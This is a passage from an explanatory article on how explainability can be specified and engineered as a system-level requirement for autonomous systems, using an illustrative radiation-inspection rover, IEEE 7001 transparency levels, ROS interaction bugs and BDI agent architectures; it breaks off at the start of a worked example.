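# Explainability and interpretability as system-level requirements for autonomous systems

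## What does it mean for a whole autonomous system to be explainable?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars and delivery drones are autonomous systems, and so are some software programs, such as those that shortlist job applicants. The physical ones usually combine sensors, learned models that interpret the sensor data, planners, controllers and safety mechanisms. Roughly, a system is explainable if people can find out why it did what it did. Researchers first studied explainability mostly in single learned models, asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input. Engineers and regulators now ask for explainability in the whole system, which is harder to provide because many failures arise from how the parts interact and do not show up in any single part.

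*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste held in steel drums. The rover takes a radiation reading at each waypoint to check that the drums are sound, keeps a set distance from them, and avoids areas of high radiation where it can. Suppose that it has three parts: a learned detector that finds obstacles in camera images, a planner that chooses the route, and an independent safety monitor that measures distances with its own sensor and can apply the brakes whatever the planner has chosen. The rover moves at 0.5 m/s and must stay 1 m from the drums. These parts and numbers are illustrative.

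### The terms

A component is one part of a system, such as the rover's detector or its brake controller. Engineers divide requirements, the demands a system must meet, into two kinds. Functional requirements state what the system must do, such as take a radiation reading at every waypoint. Non-functional requirements state what qualities it must have, such as speed, security or understandability. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) classifies explainability as a non-functional requirement.

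A system-level requirement, such as the 1 m rule, applies to the behaviour of the whole system. No component can satisfy it alone, because the system can still fail if the planner doesn't use a perfect detector's output or the brakes respond late to a perfect plan.

Interpretability, explainability and transparency are also distinct. Interpretability is how far a person can directly understand the internal workings of a model or system. A planner made of twenty readable rules is far more interpretable than a neural network with millions of numerical weights. Explainability is the ability of a system, or of tools attached to it, to give a particular audience information that helps it understand a particular behaviour. Transparency is the availability of accurate information about how a system works and what it did. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues,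 2026) treats transparency as a quality that makes explainability possible, but transparency alone does not provide it. A rover that stores every sensor value and every command is very transparent, but those records may not be enough for an operator to understand why it stopped.

A system can also be explainable without having interpretable parts. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) explains crashes of a simulated car without examining the inside of its neural controller. The method removes obstacles from the scene, runs the simulation again and checks whether the same crash recurs. In one scene, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to reproduce the crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone did not prevent it, but removing obstacles 1 and 3 together did. This explains the behaviour of the whole car in terms of the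 obstacles, but an engineer would still not know which part of the car to repair.

*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) borrows the word "explanandum" from the philosophy of science for the thing to be explained, such as an unexpected stop. It also distinguishes faithful explanations, which report what actually produced the behaviour, from plausible made-up stories, which may satisfy the listener just as well even though they are false.

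The literature has not settled these words, and the definitions above are one choice among several. Luckcuck and colleagues found no detailed definition of explainability for autonomous systems that others could easily reuse. Four years later Farrell and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked universally accepted definitions of explainability, transparency and interpretability. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found a definition of explainability, even an implicit one, in only 56. (Their search terms favoured systems that explain or diagnose themselves, so the count describes that corner of the field.)

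Beyer and colleagues regard interpretability as largely passive, since the system discloses its workings and the user has to make sense of them. Leue and colleagues define it as a system's ability to convey meaning to a person in terms that the person can understand, which is something the system does. The disagreement matters in practice because a contract for an "interpretable" rover would require a different machine under each definition.

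### One stop, three histories

Suppose the rover is travelling from Waypoint A to Waypoint B on a route that heads towards a row of drums and turns off before reaching them. To the operator's surprise, the rover stops before the turn. The obvious tool for investigating the stop is a heat map, which colours the camera image to show which pixels most influenced the detector's output. The heat map is brightest over the nearest drum. The operator might then ask whether the rover stopped because the detector found the drum.

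A rover's stop could have several causes. The planner may have received an obstacle detection, classed the route as blocked and commanded a stop. Or the planner may have discarded the detection because the route turned off in good time, and commanded the rover to carry on, but the safety monitor overrode it because a fault in the monitor's own sensor produced a reading below 1 m. In a third case, the detection was correct but reached the planner one second late. The rover had covered 0.5 m in that second, so the planner assumed it had 1.5 m of room when only 1 m remained. It started the turn too late, and the monitor braked when the rover reached the distance limit.

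The heat map can be identical in all three cases. It shows an operator which part of the image most influenced the detector, but not whether the planner used the detection, the safety monitor overrode the planner, or a late message caused the stop. The three cases also need different repairs. The planner's blocking rule may need changing in the first, the monitor needs a new sensor in the second, and someone has to find out what delayed the message in the third.

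Beyer and colleagues go further and argue that heat maps are not explanations at all. Highlighted pixels in a medical scan may help a doctor, they argue, but the doctor still has to supply the causal link between the pixels and the diagnosis. This seems too strict. If a heat map shows that the detector responded to a shadow and not to a drum, an engineer who works on the detector learns something about why it behaved as it did. But the operator asked about the behaviour of the whole rover, not just the detector.

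Simulated driving shows the same pattern. The tests in *MoDitector* (2025) produced collisions that look much alike from outside but trace back to perception, prediction, planning or control. In one, the planning module chose a safe path but the control module responded too late to follow it, so anyone who examined only the planner would have found nothing wrong.

Moreover, some parts of a driving system do not make the kind of decisions that explanation tools for models address. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes two systems, Apollo and Autoware, which have modules for perception, planning and control, a module that coordinates all the others, and middleware that carries messages between them. Heat maps are not used to explain middleware, though a late message may well originate there.

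The rover's safety monitor raises a different problem. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that if a part operates entirely separately from the parts that decide and explain, its behaviour will be hard to explain. But the nuclear sector may want this separation. Farrell and colleagues report that, for one nuclear inspection robot, the safety system and the control system must be physically separate and independent.

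### Failures between components

A late message is one example of a failure that exists only between components. Such failures include timing errors, mismatched assumptions, lost or mishandled state, and conflicting commands. In *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied ten open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework in which separate programs exchange messages. They identified 364 interaction bugs among 1,402 closed bug reports, about a quarter, and analysed a random 121 of them in detail. Of these, 83 were in the exchanges between the robot's own programs, and the rest involved its hardware or surroundings.

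Poor synchronisation accounted for 12 of the 121. One navigation program crashed because it deleted its old map when a new one arrived, while a routine triggered by a laser scan was still reading the old one. Four came from wrong assumptions about incoming data, such as a program that assumed the wrong format for a timestamp. Seven came from mishandled state. In one of these, a camera driver did not check whether the camera was already running, so a second start request crashed it. The rover's equivalent would be a planner that restarts halfway round the store and no longer has the list of high-radiation areas. In a case of conflicting commands, developers of a robot-arm package had assigned the same joint to several controllers, and control of the joint failed.

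Chen and colleagues searched by keyword and dropped reports without a clear description or a fix, so "a quarter" is a rough share, and nobody can tell from bug reports how often finished robots fail in use. The cases do establish that such faults occur in widely used software, and that developers could find and repair them once they looked at the exchange between parts as well as the parts themselves.

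NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, the pilot's account of a flight by the small Mars helicopter Ingenuity on 22 May 2021, describes a clearer example. The helicopter's camera took 30 pictures of the ground a second. For each picture, the navigation algorithm used the timestamp to predict where known surface features should appear, then used any difference between the prediction and the picture to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude. About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in the image pipeline lost one picture, and every later picture arrived with an inaccurate timestamp. From then on, the algorithm kept correcting for errors that did not exist. The helicopter swung back and forth, tilting more than 20 degrees, but it landed safely within about 5 m of its target because its designers had left a wide margin for errors, including errors in timing.

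The later pictures were usable, and the algorithm carried out its steps as designed. Even an accurate explanation of which rocks and ripples it had picked out in any one picture would have missed the cause, which was a mismatch between a picture and its timestamp. An engineer could find that mismatch only by following the data from one component to the next.

### From models to systems

Beyer and colleagues trace explainable AI back to 1994, when researchers built a flight-simulation agent meant to generate explanations, and they date the name to 2004. The field grew as AI models became more complex, and its methods mostly address those models. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) still ranks explainable AI as the most prominent application area for explainability, with work under way on other technical systems.

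A January 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, took up the wider question for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. In *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019) used "explainability" to mean a capability of both the system and its engineering tools. They gave four reasons why such systems are hard to understand, only the last of which involves learning: the physical processes are complex, the software is distributed and does many things at once, the connections change as cars move or machines join a network, and the systems often learn and adapt.

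Bohlender and Köhl give the example of a car's navigation system that sends the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because a radio message reported an accident on the stretch in between. A driver who completely understood the route-finding algorithm could still be baffled without knowing about the message. They also concluded that a system is explainable only in some respect and to some audience, which strongly affects how the requirement should be written.

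In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) treated explainability as a question of specification, the detailed description of a system against which engineers build and check it. They observed that existing guidance on explanations dealt with AI in general, not autonomous systems, and did not define what counts as an explanation. They argued that explainability belongs in the specification and design from the start, with the same importance as every other requirement, and that the prospect of having to explain a crash should shape the architecture. Their discussion of robot swarms provides the clearest support for considering the system as a whole. Engineers can specify each robot in the conventional way, but the behaviour that matters emerges from the robots' interactions with each other and with their environment.

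The report by Farrell and colleagues, dated 25 June 2026, came out of a 30-person workshop at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands in June 2024. It agrees closely with the two earlier documents, but the three are not independent, because some of the same specialists were involved. Mohammad Reza Mousavi gave a keynote at Dagstuhl and co-wrote the 2022 article, Maike Schwammberger attended both Dagstuhl and the 2024 workshop, and two of the three people behind the rover example helped to organise that workshop. All three documents record what specialists concluded in discussion, and none tested whether explainable systems fail less often or whether investigators find causes faster with them. The agreement is therefore good evidence of what this community thinks it needs, but weaker evidence that the need is as great as they believe.

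Farrell and colleagues describe more fully what explanations are for. They call explainability "a central requirement for real-world autonomous systems" because many different people have to deal with them. Regulators may want to know about the engineering as well as the behaviour, for instance whether the developers tested enough. People who share a task with the machine need to coordinate with it safely, and investigators and lawyers need to trace a fault after an incident. They also note that separate teams often develop the subsystems independently, which raises the risk of unforeseen interactions between them.

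The report pairs explainability with accountability, which it describes as "an explicit engineering concern" and not something to add after deployment. Farrell and colleagues mean that people must be able to trace actions and decisions to the components, functions or processes that originated them, with evidence of how and why an outcome came about. This is stricter than requiring an understandable answer. A rover that reported "I stopped because there was a drum ahead" would give its operator an understandable answer in each of the three histories above, but accountability would also require its builders to make sure that someone could establish afterwards which of the three had happened.

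## How is explainability written as a requirement that can be checked?

Suppose the company that runs the waste store writes into its purchase contract that "the rover shall be explainable". Nobody could prove that a delivered rover breaks this clause, because it doesn't specify what the rover must explain, to whom, how soon or how accurately. Specialists in requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that works out and records what a system must do, have spent several years listing what such a clause omits.

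### A definition with blanks to fill in

Much of the later work starts from *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019), whose long-term aim was a standard process for certifying explainable software. In its definition, which Leue and colleagues restate in a common notation, a system S is explainable if some means M can produce an explanation of an explanandum X for a target group G in a context C. An explanation is information that makes any representative member of G understand X, or a chosen aspect of it, when they process that information in C.

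The means M can be part of the system, a separate program, or an engineer who writes a manual. A system that produces the explanation itself is self-explainable. The "representative member" is someone with the group's typical knowledge and abilities, so one driver who cannot read a map does not make a navigation system unexplainable to drivers. In Bohlender and Köhl's motorway example, an engineer can understand the detour from the raw log of traffic messages, while an average driver needs a symbol on the map where the accident happened. Their earlier definition did not include context, but they suggested adding it because people need time to take in an explanation. A complicated matter may be explainable to someone at leisure but not to someone in a hurry.

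"Understand" is the hardest word to pin down. Bohlender and Köhl insist that feeling one has understood is not enough. They suggest measuring effects instead, such as whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the explanation. They also note that this measure can fail, because an engineer who is simply given the fix can apply it without understanding anything. The definition therefore becomes testable only when somebody chooses a measure of understanding and accepts its weaknesses.

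Three later groups altered the definition. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022), in *Explainable software systems*, combined a literature review with a workshop of six philosophers and psychologists. They replaced the means with an "explainer", which gives an addressee a body of information that enables the addressee to understand some aspect of the system. The explainer can be a person, as in their example of a doctor who explains a hospital diagnosis system's findings to a patient who cannot interpret them. That system is explainable to the patient under the general definition, but not under the narrower reading they adopt for their own work, which requires the system to explain itself directly to its end user. A contract for the rover would have to specify whether the rover must explain itself directly to its operator, because an operator alone on the night shift cannot use a message that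 only an engineer can read.

Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems*, kept the structure of Köhl's definition and made it measurable. In their example, a robot and a nurse on a hospital ward compete for the same medical kit, and the nurse wants to know what decides the outcome. They define the context as a set of factors that sensors can record, such as the robot's speed, position and battery charge. They distinguish four levels of explainability. At the first level, the system ignores the need for explanation. At the second, it collects data on the relevant factors. At the third, it explains a particular event, and at the fourth, it explains how the factors affect the outcome on average.

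Bersani and colleagues also added a pass mark. If Q is the measured quality of the explanations that a means M produces, the requirement is Q(M) ≥ ε, where the people who receive the explanations choose the threshold ε. For instance, the nurse might rate a sample of explanations from 1 to 5, with an average of 4 as the threshold. A system can fail this version of the requirement, which is an advance. But the rating measures the nurse's satisfaction, so a fluent but false explanation might score 5.

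Schwammberger and colleagues added a goal for the explanation, written θ, and Leue and colleagues reproduce this definition. The same stop needs one explanation to get the rover moving again and another to decide who pays for the damage.

### Separating the explainer from the explained

The definitions so far describe one system in one context. Leue and colleagues distinguish two systems, each with its own context. An explaining system S_E, in context C_E, produces an explanation of something about an explained system S_X, which was in context C_X. In their example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, an app on his phone shows a message that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The app is S_E and the machine is S_X, and the contexts differ because Bob reads the message at a different time and in a different place.

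Köhl's means M could already lie outside the system, so the split between systems is less new than Leue and colleagues suggest. The second context is more useful because it lets them define timing exactly. If t_X is the time of the event and t_E the time of the explanation, then t_E < t_X describes a warning, t_E = t_X a running commentary, and t_E > t_X an account given afterwards. For the rover, C_X is the aisle where it stopped. C_E might be the control room a few seconds later or an inquiry the following year, and an adequate explanation would be very different in each.

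From this definition and earlier catalogues Leue and colleagues derive one overall requirement, R0, and nine that support it:

- **R0, explainability:** the explained system must be explainable to a target group, in a context, with respect to an explanandum.
- **R1, producibility:** the explaining system must have a means of producing explanations.
- **R2, understandability:** the information must contribute to the understanding of any representative of the group.
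- **R3, presentation:** those representatives must be able to comprehend the form of the explanation.
- **R4, content:** they must be able to interpret what it means.
- **R5, correctness:** the explanation must follow from provably correct models of the system and its context.
- **R6, goodness:** the explanation must be correct and must measurably help people understand.
- **R7, timing:** the explaining system should be able to deliver it before, during or after the event.
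- **R8, scope:** it should be able to cover either a single event or the system's general behaviour.
- **R9, modelability:** it should be possible to model the audience, the context, the explained system and the explanation itself.

The requirements depend on one another. Goodness (R6) requires both correctness and understandability, and correctness requires the models in R9. Leue and colleagues also write R6 into the definition of an explanation, so a false account does not count as one. They concede, however, that a completely correct model of the context is a problem because any model idealises the world. A provably correct model of a learned detector may also be unattainable.

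Leue and colleagues tried the list on two invented scenes at a road junction, one with a commuter and one with an ambulance driver. This shows that the requirements make sense together, but not that they are the right ones. They call the set very high-level and incomplete, although they also describe it in their conclusion as the minimal set for building such systems. None of the ten requirements contains a number. A contract writer can use them to notice a missing item, such as timing, but still has to find out what the people around the rover need.

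### Asking people what they need explained

One way to begin is to list situations in which someone needs an explanation. In *Cases for Explainable Software Systems*, Sadeghi, Klös and Vogelsang (2021) sort the reasons for needing one into training, interaction, debugging and validation. End users mostly need explanations for the first two, and experts for the last two. The paper divides interaction into cases where the system disobeys, fails or acts on information the user lacks. For example, a household robot might ignore an order to hang the washing on the balcony because it expects rain, or a robotic vacuum cleaner might spin on the spot because its bumper needs refitting.

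An analyst could take the same headings to the rover's operators and ask what they would want to know if it refused to visit a waypoint, stopped in an aisle or took a long route. Sadeghi and colleagues expect the need for an explanation to be greater when a decision is complex, costly or rare, and an unplanned stop beside radioactive waste is costly and should be rare.

Asking people directly whether they want explanations can overstate the need, because they tend to say yes when they see no drawback. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "why-not mentality". Answers about imagined situations also don't reliably show what people want in real ones. Researchers have tried to detect the need for explanations from biometric signals instead, but so far without reliable results.

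Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues compared focus groups, interviews and an online survey as ways of asking staff at a large German IT consultancy what they needed explained in their web-based personnel software. Two focus groups of six people met for a little over 70 minutes each, 18 people gave individual interviews, and the survey produced 188 usable responses. Interviews yielded the most distinct needs per participant for the time spent. The survey collected the most needs overall, but many were repeats. Participants who answered freely before seeing a checklist of types of need named more needs, and a wider variety of them, than those who saw the checklist from the start.

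Part of that last advantage may come from extra time, since interviews averaged nearly 16 minutes with the late checklist and about 12 with the early one. The survey analysis also discarded answers such as "I have no needs", so the 188 responses cannot show how many employees were content without explanations. Still, the advice to let people talk first and prompt them afterwards seems sensible for finding out what to explain, and it takes little effort to follow.

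Chazette and Schneider (2020), in *Explainability as a non-functional requirement*, asked a question closer to the rover's case. They asked 107 people, 90 in Brazil and 17 in Germany, to imagine that a navigation system had sent them along an unfamiliar route on a journey they had made before. Of 127 responses (some people answered for both a phone and a car), 91 expressed interest or extreme interest in an explanation. These were 19 of the 20 responses about navigation systems in cars and 72 of the 107 about phones. They suggest that drivers need explanations more urgently because they have less time to decide, although 20 people is a small group to support that conclusion.

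Participants also suggested what a good explanation would contain. Of 103 coded suggestions, 55 were about why the route had changed, 36 about which information had led to the change, and only 12 about how the algorithm worked. This supports a short message giving the cause and the evidence for it over an explanation of how the software works. Two thirds of participants wanted explanations only on request, and a further 28% only when something exceptional happened. The participants were comfortable with technology and were thinking about everyday software, where a missed explanation seldom matters much. Operators of a nuclear inspection robot may well answer differently, so they should be surveyed too.

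### What explanations cost

Chazette and Schneider asked the same participants about the drawbacks of explanations. Of 177 coded drawbacks, 48 concerned unnecessary information, 35 annoyance or boredom, 28 interference with using the system (such as a cluttered screen or interrupted work), and 16 lost time. Another 24 concerned badly worded explanations, which participants thought could leave them understanding less.

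Chazette and colleagues later catalogued 57 qualities of a system that explanations can affect, often for better or worse. An explanation can speed up a user's decision or delay it while the user reads. It can help developers improve a program's performance, but producing it takes memory and computing time, and the extra logging can make it harder for a system to respond within fixed deadlines. On the rover, an explanation program that shared a processor with the planner could delay a message. Explanations can also distract people at a dangerous moment, disclose trade secrets and help an attacker. For example, an intruder who learns which readings make the safety monitor brake would know how to immobilise the rover.

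Explainability can conflict with privacy in subtle ways, because a true explanation to one person may reveal something about another. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that the employer rejected them for asking for too much pay. If the applicant then sees a very similar application succeed, they can work out roughly what the successful candidate will earn.

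A specification should state who receives which information and when, rather than require the system to explain everything to everyone.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels

Surveys of app users and office staff leave out the people who certify the rover, investigate its accidents or argue about them in court. These people are few and know their fields well, so interviews and workshops are the obvious way to reach them. Obaidi, Klünder and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts preferred such methods for users with deep domain knowledge. An analyst could record each piece of information an investigator asks for while working through an imagined collision.

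IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), also offers a starting point. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft of the standard, which was numbered P7001. The draft uses slightly different terms from those used so far. It defines transparency as the transfer of honest, relevant and meaningful information to a stakeholder, and explainability as the part of transparency that non-experts can access.

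The draft names five groups of stakeholders and gives each a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a property that an assessor can judge present or absent. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time would have or could easily add, and deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice.

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scales with an imaginary company that wants to sell a robot vacuum cleaner to hospitals and writes a transparency specification before designing the robot.

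| Stakeholder group | Examples of what the levels require | Levels chosen for the hospital vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1: a manual; 2: an interactive guide or simulation; 3: a "why did you just do that?" function; 4: a "what would you do if…?" function | 1 and 2 |
| General public and bystanders | 1: the machine makes clear that it is a machine; 2: information about the data it collects | 1 and 2 |
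| Safety certifiers | 2: a description of the system and how its makers validated it; 3: a simulation or other high-level model | 3 |
| Accident investigators | Recording and logging, from basic playback to tools for analysis | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 1: certified quality management; 2: an ethical risk assessment; 3: processes of ethical governance; 4: complete audit trails | 4 |

The company also gives reasons for stopping at these levels. The cleaner needs no "why" function because it has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. Investigators do not need the two highest levels because the behaviours are few and the cleaner does not learn. By the same reasoning, the rover, with its learned detector and hazardous surroundings, would probably need higher levels. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing levels by assessing the harm that could follow if the system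 fails, and they see value in having to justify each level left out.

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3. Winfield and colleagues summarise the levels for robots as follows, and the last column applies them to the rover.

| Level | What the designers must provide | On the rover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback | Video of the aisle |
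| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs | Distance readings, the operator's commands, commands to wheels and brakes |
| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions | The planner's decision to stop or carry on |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | The planner classed the route as blocked, or assumed 1.5 m of room |
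| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A timeline of the detector, planner and monitor |

Video would look much the same in all three histories of the rover's stop. A level 3 log would show whether the planner commanded the stop, which separates the first history from the other two. A level 4 log would show that in the third history the planner overestimated how much room the rover had. That failure began with a delay in messages between components, but none of the levels explicitly requires a record of when messages passed. An investigator would have to infer the delay by comparing timestamps.

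### Are the standards too abstract to test?

Walke and colleagues, cited by Leue and colleagues, concluded that the provisions of the European Union's AI Act are so abstract that engineers struggle to derive explainability metrics from them. IEEE 7001 is more specific, but some of the same criticism applies. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single stakeholder group, and for most robots a user manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues themselves say that a claim of compliance alone would mislead, and they want manufacturers to report a level for every group.

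An assessor can confirm that the rover has a "why did you just do that?" function and that it answers in text or speech. The standard's definition of transparency excludes false or deceptive answers, but the level sets no deadline for answering and no maximum error rate. An assessor would therefore have no agreed figure for distinguishing a rover that answers correctly half the time, after a minute's delay, from one that almost always answers correctly and at once.

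Winfield and colleagues explain that the definitions lack detail partly because they had to cover toys, vehicles and loan software and still permit a yes-or-no answer. Members of the working group also disagreed about whether a system should interpret its own behaviour at all, since an interpretation can introduce errors that a plain log would not. They expected narrower standards for particular fields to supply the detail.

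The criticism is fair for the user levels but weaker for the investigator levels, where the log can be checked for time-stamped brake commands. A general standard can reasonably leave the figures to others as long as someone writes them down, which for the rover is whoever drafts the contract.

### Rewriting the rover's requirement

*From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) lists ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement, derived from a literature review, three interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. Verifiability and completeness are especially relevant to the rover. A verifiable requirement contains measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages, and a complete one states the actor, the trigger, the system's behaviour and the expected outcome.

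They also built a drafting tool that uses a language model to check text against the ten properties, but it sometimes produced requirements that nobody could test. One required a mathematics app to "provide in-app explanations to make the user interface […] easier to understand", without specifying which parts were hard, when the explanations should appear or how to tell whether they had worked. In a trial with six practitioners, the tool cut the average drafting time from 111 to 85 seconds, while 18 developers saw no significant difference in quality between its requirements and handwritten ones. These are small studies based on app reviews, but the mathematics app requirement has the same faults as "the rover shall be explainable".

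A checkable version for the rover might read, "After any unplanned stop, the rover shall report to the operator within 5 seconds which component triggered the stop and on what evidence, and shall identify the component correctly in at least 99% of cases." Both figures are again illustrative. This wording specifies every parameter in the definitions except the goal.

| Parameter | Value in the rover's requirement |
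|---|---|
| Explained system, S_X | The whole rover, including the detector, planner and safety monitor |
| Explaining system, S_E | The rover itself, which makes it self-explainable |
| Means, M | A program that composes the message; the designers choose how to build it |
| Explanandum, X | An unplanned stop, and in particular which component triggered it |
| Target group, G | The rover's operators |
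| Context of the event, C_X | The store at the moment of the stop |
| Context of the explanation, C_E | The operator's workplace, no more than 5 seconds later |
| Goal, θ | Not stated, but presumably to help the operator decide what to do next |
| Threshold, ε | The correct component in at least 99% of cases |

Two terms still need definitions. An unplanned stop could be defined as any stop that is neither part of the planned route nor requested by the operator, and the component that triggered it as the one that issued the first command to stop. Without these definitions, the supplier and the customer could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the rover had passed.

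In the first history, the correct message names the planner and cites the obstacle detection. In the second, it names the safety monitor and cites a reading below 1 m. The operator can compare that reading with the camera image and see that it is wrong. In the third, the message again names the monitor and cites its distance reading. This message is true and satisfies the requirement, but it omits the late detection that caused the problem. It may be enough for an operator deciding whether to restart the rover, but an investigator needs more, so the contract should contain a separate requirement for the record, perhaps level 4 of IEEE 7001.

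The wording has other gaps. The 99% applies to the component's name but not to the evidence, so a message could name the right component and cite the wrong reading. A useless explainer can also get a high overall percentage. If the planner triggered 199 of 200 stops, a program that always named the planner would score 99.5% but be wrong the one time the monitor intervened. The test should therefore count results separately for each component, even though confirming a figure as high as 99% already takes many staged stops.

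The requirement also does not test whether operators understand the message, which was the point of Köhl's definition. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues left correctness and suitability for the audience out of their ten properties because nobody can judge either from the wording alone. Someone has to show the messages to representative operators and observe whether the operators then act correctly.

Mathematical logic offers another kind of check, made on a model of the system before anyone builds it. Finkbeiner and colleagues write one such requirement as:

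□ (ψ → ∃X. Kₐ(X causes ψ))

Here ψ is the event to be explained, and a is the person or program that needs the explanation. The box means "at every moment", and Kₐ means "a knows that". The formula therefore means that whenever ψ happens, there is some X that a knows caused ψ. For a to know this, X must be the cause in every possible run of the system that would have looked the same to a up to that point. Roughly, a cause captures the smallest changes to the actions in a run that would have prevented the event.

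If the operator's screen shows only the word "stopped", the three histories look identical but have different causes, so the operator does not know the cause and the rover fails the check. A message that names the component lets the operator tell the first history from the others. The basic version of the formula limits the causes to a's own actions, but the underlying definition lets engineers choose whose actions count. For the rover, they would include the actions of its components.

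Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the method on examples including an auction in which the price falls until someone bids. A losing bidder who sees only their own bids cannot tell how much earlier they needed to bid. If all bids are public, the bidder can work it out, but the other bidders lose their privacy. The same logic can express both the explainability and privacy requirements, so engineers can check a design against the two together.

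Their prototype handles models with up to several thousand states. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows that the checking problem is decidable for a related logic, so an algorithm can always determine whether a finite model meets the requirement. A rover's camera images would not fit into such a model, so engineers would have to check a simplified version of the rover. The logic also assumes that the observer remembers everything and draws every valid conclusion, which a tired operator will not do. The method can reveal that a design never gives the operator enough information, but it cannot replace trials with people.

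### Functional or non-functional?

Köhl, Chazette, Bersani, Leue and their colleagues all treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, a quality of the system like speed or security. In *Towards Explainability as a Functional Requirement*, Habiba, Bogner and Wagner (2024) instead argue that it is an essential function, drawing on the perspectives of lawyers, end users and machine-learning engineers.

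The rover's requirement suggests that both sides are describing part of the same thing. Telling the operator which component triggered a stop is a function, and a tester can check whether the message appears. The 5-second limit and the 99% accuracy are qualities of that function. Explainability itself is a broad quality that the company wants, and engineers deliver it by building particular functions and setting standards for how well they must work. Chazette and Schneider similarly describe explanations as the way developers put explainability into practice.

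Calling explainability a function can still affect what gets built. Chazette and Schneider found in the literature that development teams rarely deal with requirements such as transparency, because they seem complex and projects lack time and money. Mancine, Braga and Bulcão-Neto (2026), in *Explainability Requirements Engineering in AI-enabled Systems*, report a similar problem for explainability. The research they reviewed concentrates on collecting and analysing people's needs, with much less on specifying or validating the resulting requirements, and the AI specialists they interviewed still handled explainability case by case. A function goes on the list of things to build, and somebody has to demonstrate it before delivery. But a rover that always produced a message and often blamed the wrong component would meet a contract that listed only the function, so the contract must also include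 the limits on time and accuracy.

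## What must be built into a system so that it can explain itself?

Suppose the rover's supplier responds to the new contract with a program that writes messages for the operator, but connects it only to the planner. When a faulty sensor makes the safety monitor brake, as in one of the three histories of the rover's stop, the program has received only the planner's command to continue. It can report that the cause is unknown or guess, and better software for composing sentences would make the guess more fluent without supplying the missing information.

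Greenyer and colleagues divide explaining into two steps, gathering the relevant information and putting it into a suitable form. What a system can gather depends on how engineers design it, such as which components send messages to which others and what each one discards. If a route planner deletes the routes it rejected once it has chosen one, nobody can find out later why it rejected them. For this reason, Luckcuck and colleagues, like Abeywickrama and colleagues, want engineers to design explainability in from the start.

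Some of what a system needs to explain itself can be added later. *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022) notes that engineers can add an explanation layer to an existing system. This works if the components already send the signals that the layer needs. A new program can often read the messages that a robot's other programs exchange, but it cannot read reasons that those programs never sent.

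### Routing everything through one place

Luckcuck and colleagues propose an architecture in which all of the system's information reaches a "central executive". This has two parts, an explainer and a BDI agent, which is a decision-making program that represents its beliefs, goals (desires) and chosen plans (intentions) explicitly. A belief here is just a stored logical statement, such as "there is an obstacle between Waypoint A and Waypoint B". On the rover, the BDI agent would take the place of the planner, and information would flow as follows:

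1. The detector processes a camera image and reports an obstacle at a certain position.
2. The agent turns the report into a belief.
3. The agent compares its beliefs with the conditions attached to a set of plans, which engineers wrote in advance for this mission, and chooses a plan.
4. The agent sends instructions to the wheels and follows the plan until new information triggers a different one.
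5. The explainer stores the sensor data, the resulting belief, the chosen plan and the event that triggered it.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes such a robot formally as M = ⟨S, B, G, Π⟩, where S is the set of possible states, B the robot's current beliefs, G its goals and Π its library of plan templates. These are separate, readable items, so an explainer can copy the relevant ones when the robot makes a decision. If a neural network chose the route, there would be no such items to copy. Luckcuck and colleagues therefore restrict learning to narrow functions such as recognising objects in images, so on the rover only the detector would use it.

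Explicit plans also let engineers prove things about the agent. For agents written in the Gwendolen language, a checking tool can examine every possible execution of the program before deployment. It might prove that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal. The proof covers only the agent's belief, so a rover with a faulty position sensor could believe it had reached its goal when it was in the wrong aisle.

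### "Why did you go to Waypoint C?"

In the first of two worked examples from Luckcuck and colleagues, the rover is travelling from Waypoint A to Waypoint B when the agent interprets sensor data as an obstacle. The rover abandons the trip and goes to Waypoint C, and the operator asks why it went to C instead of B.

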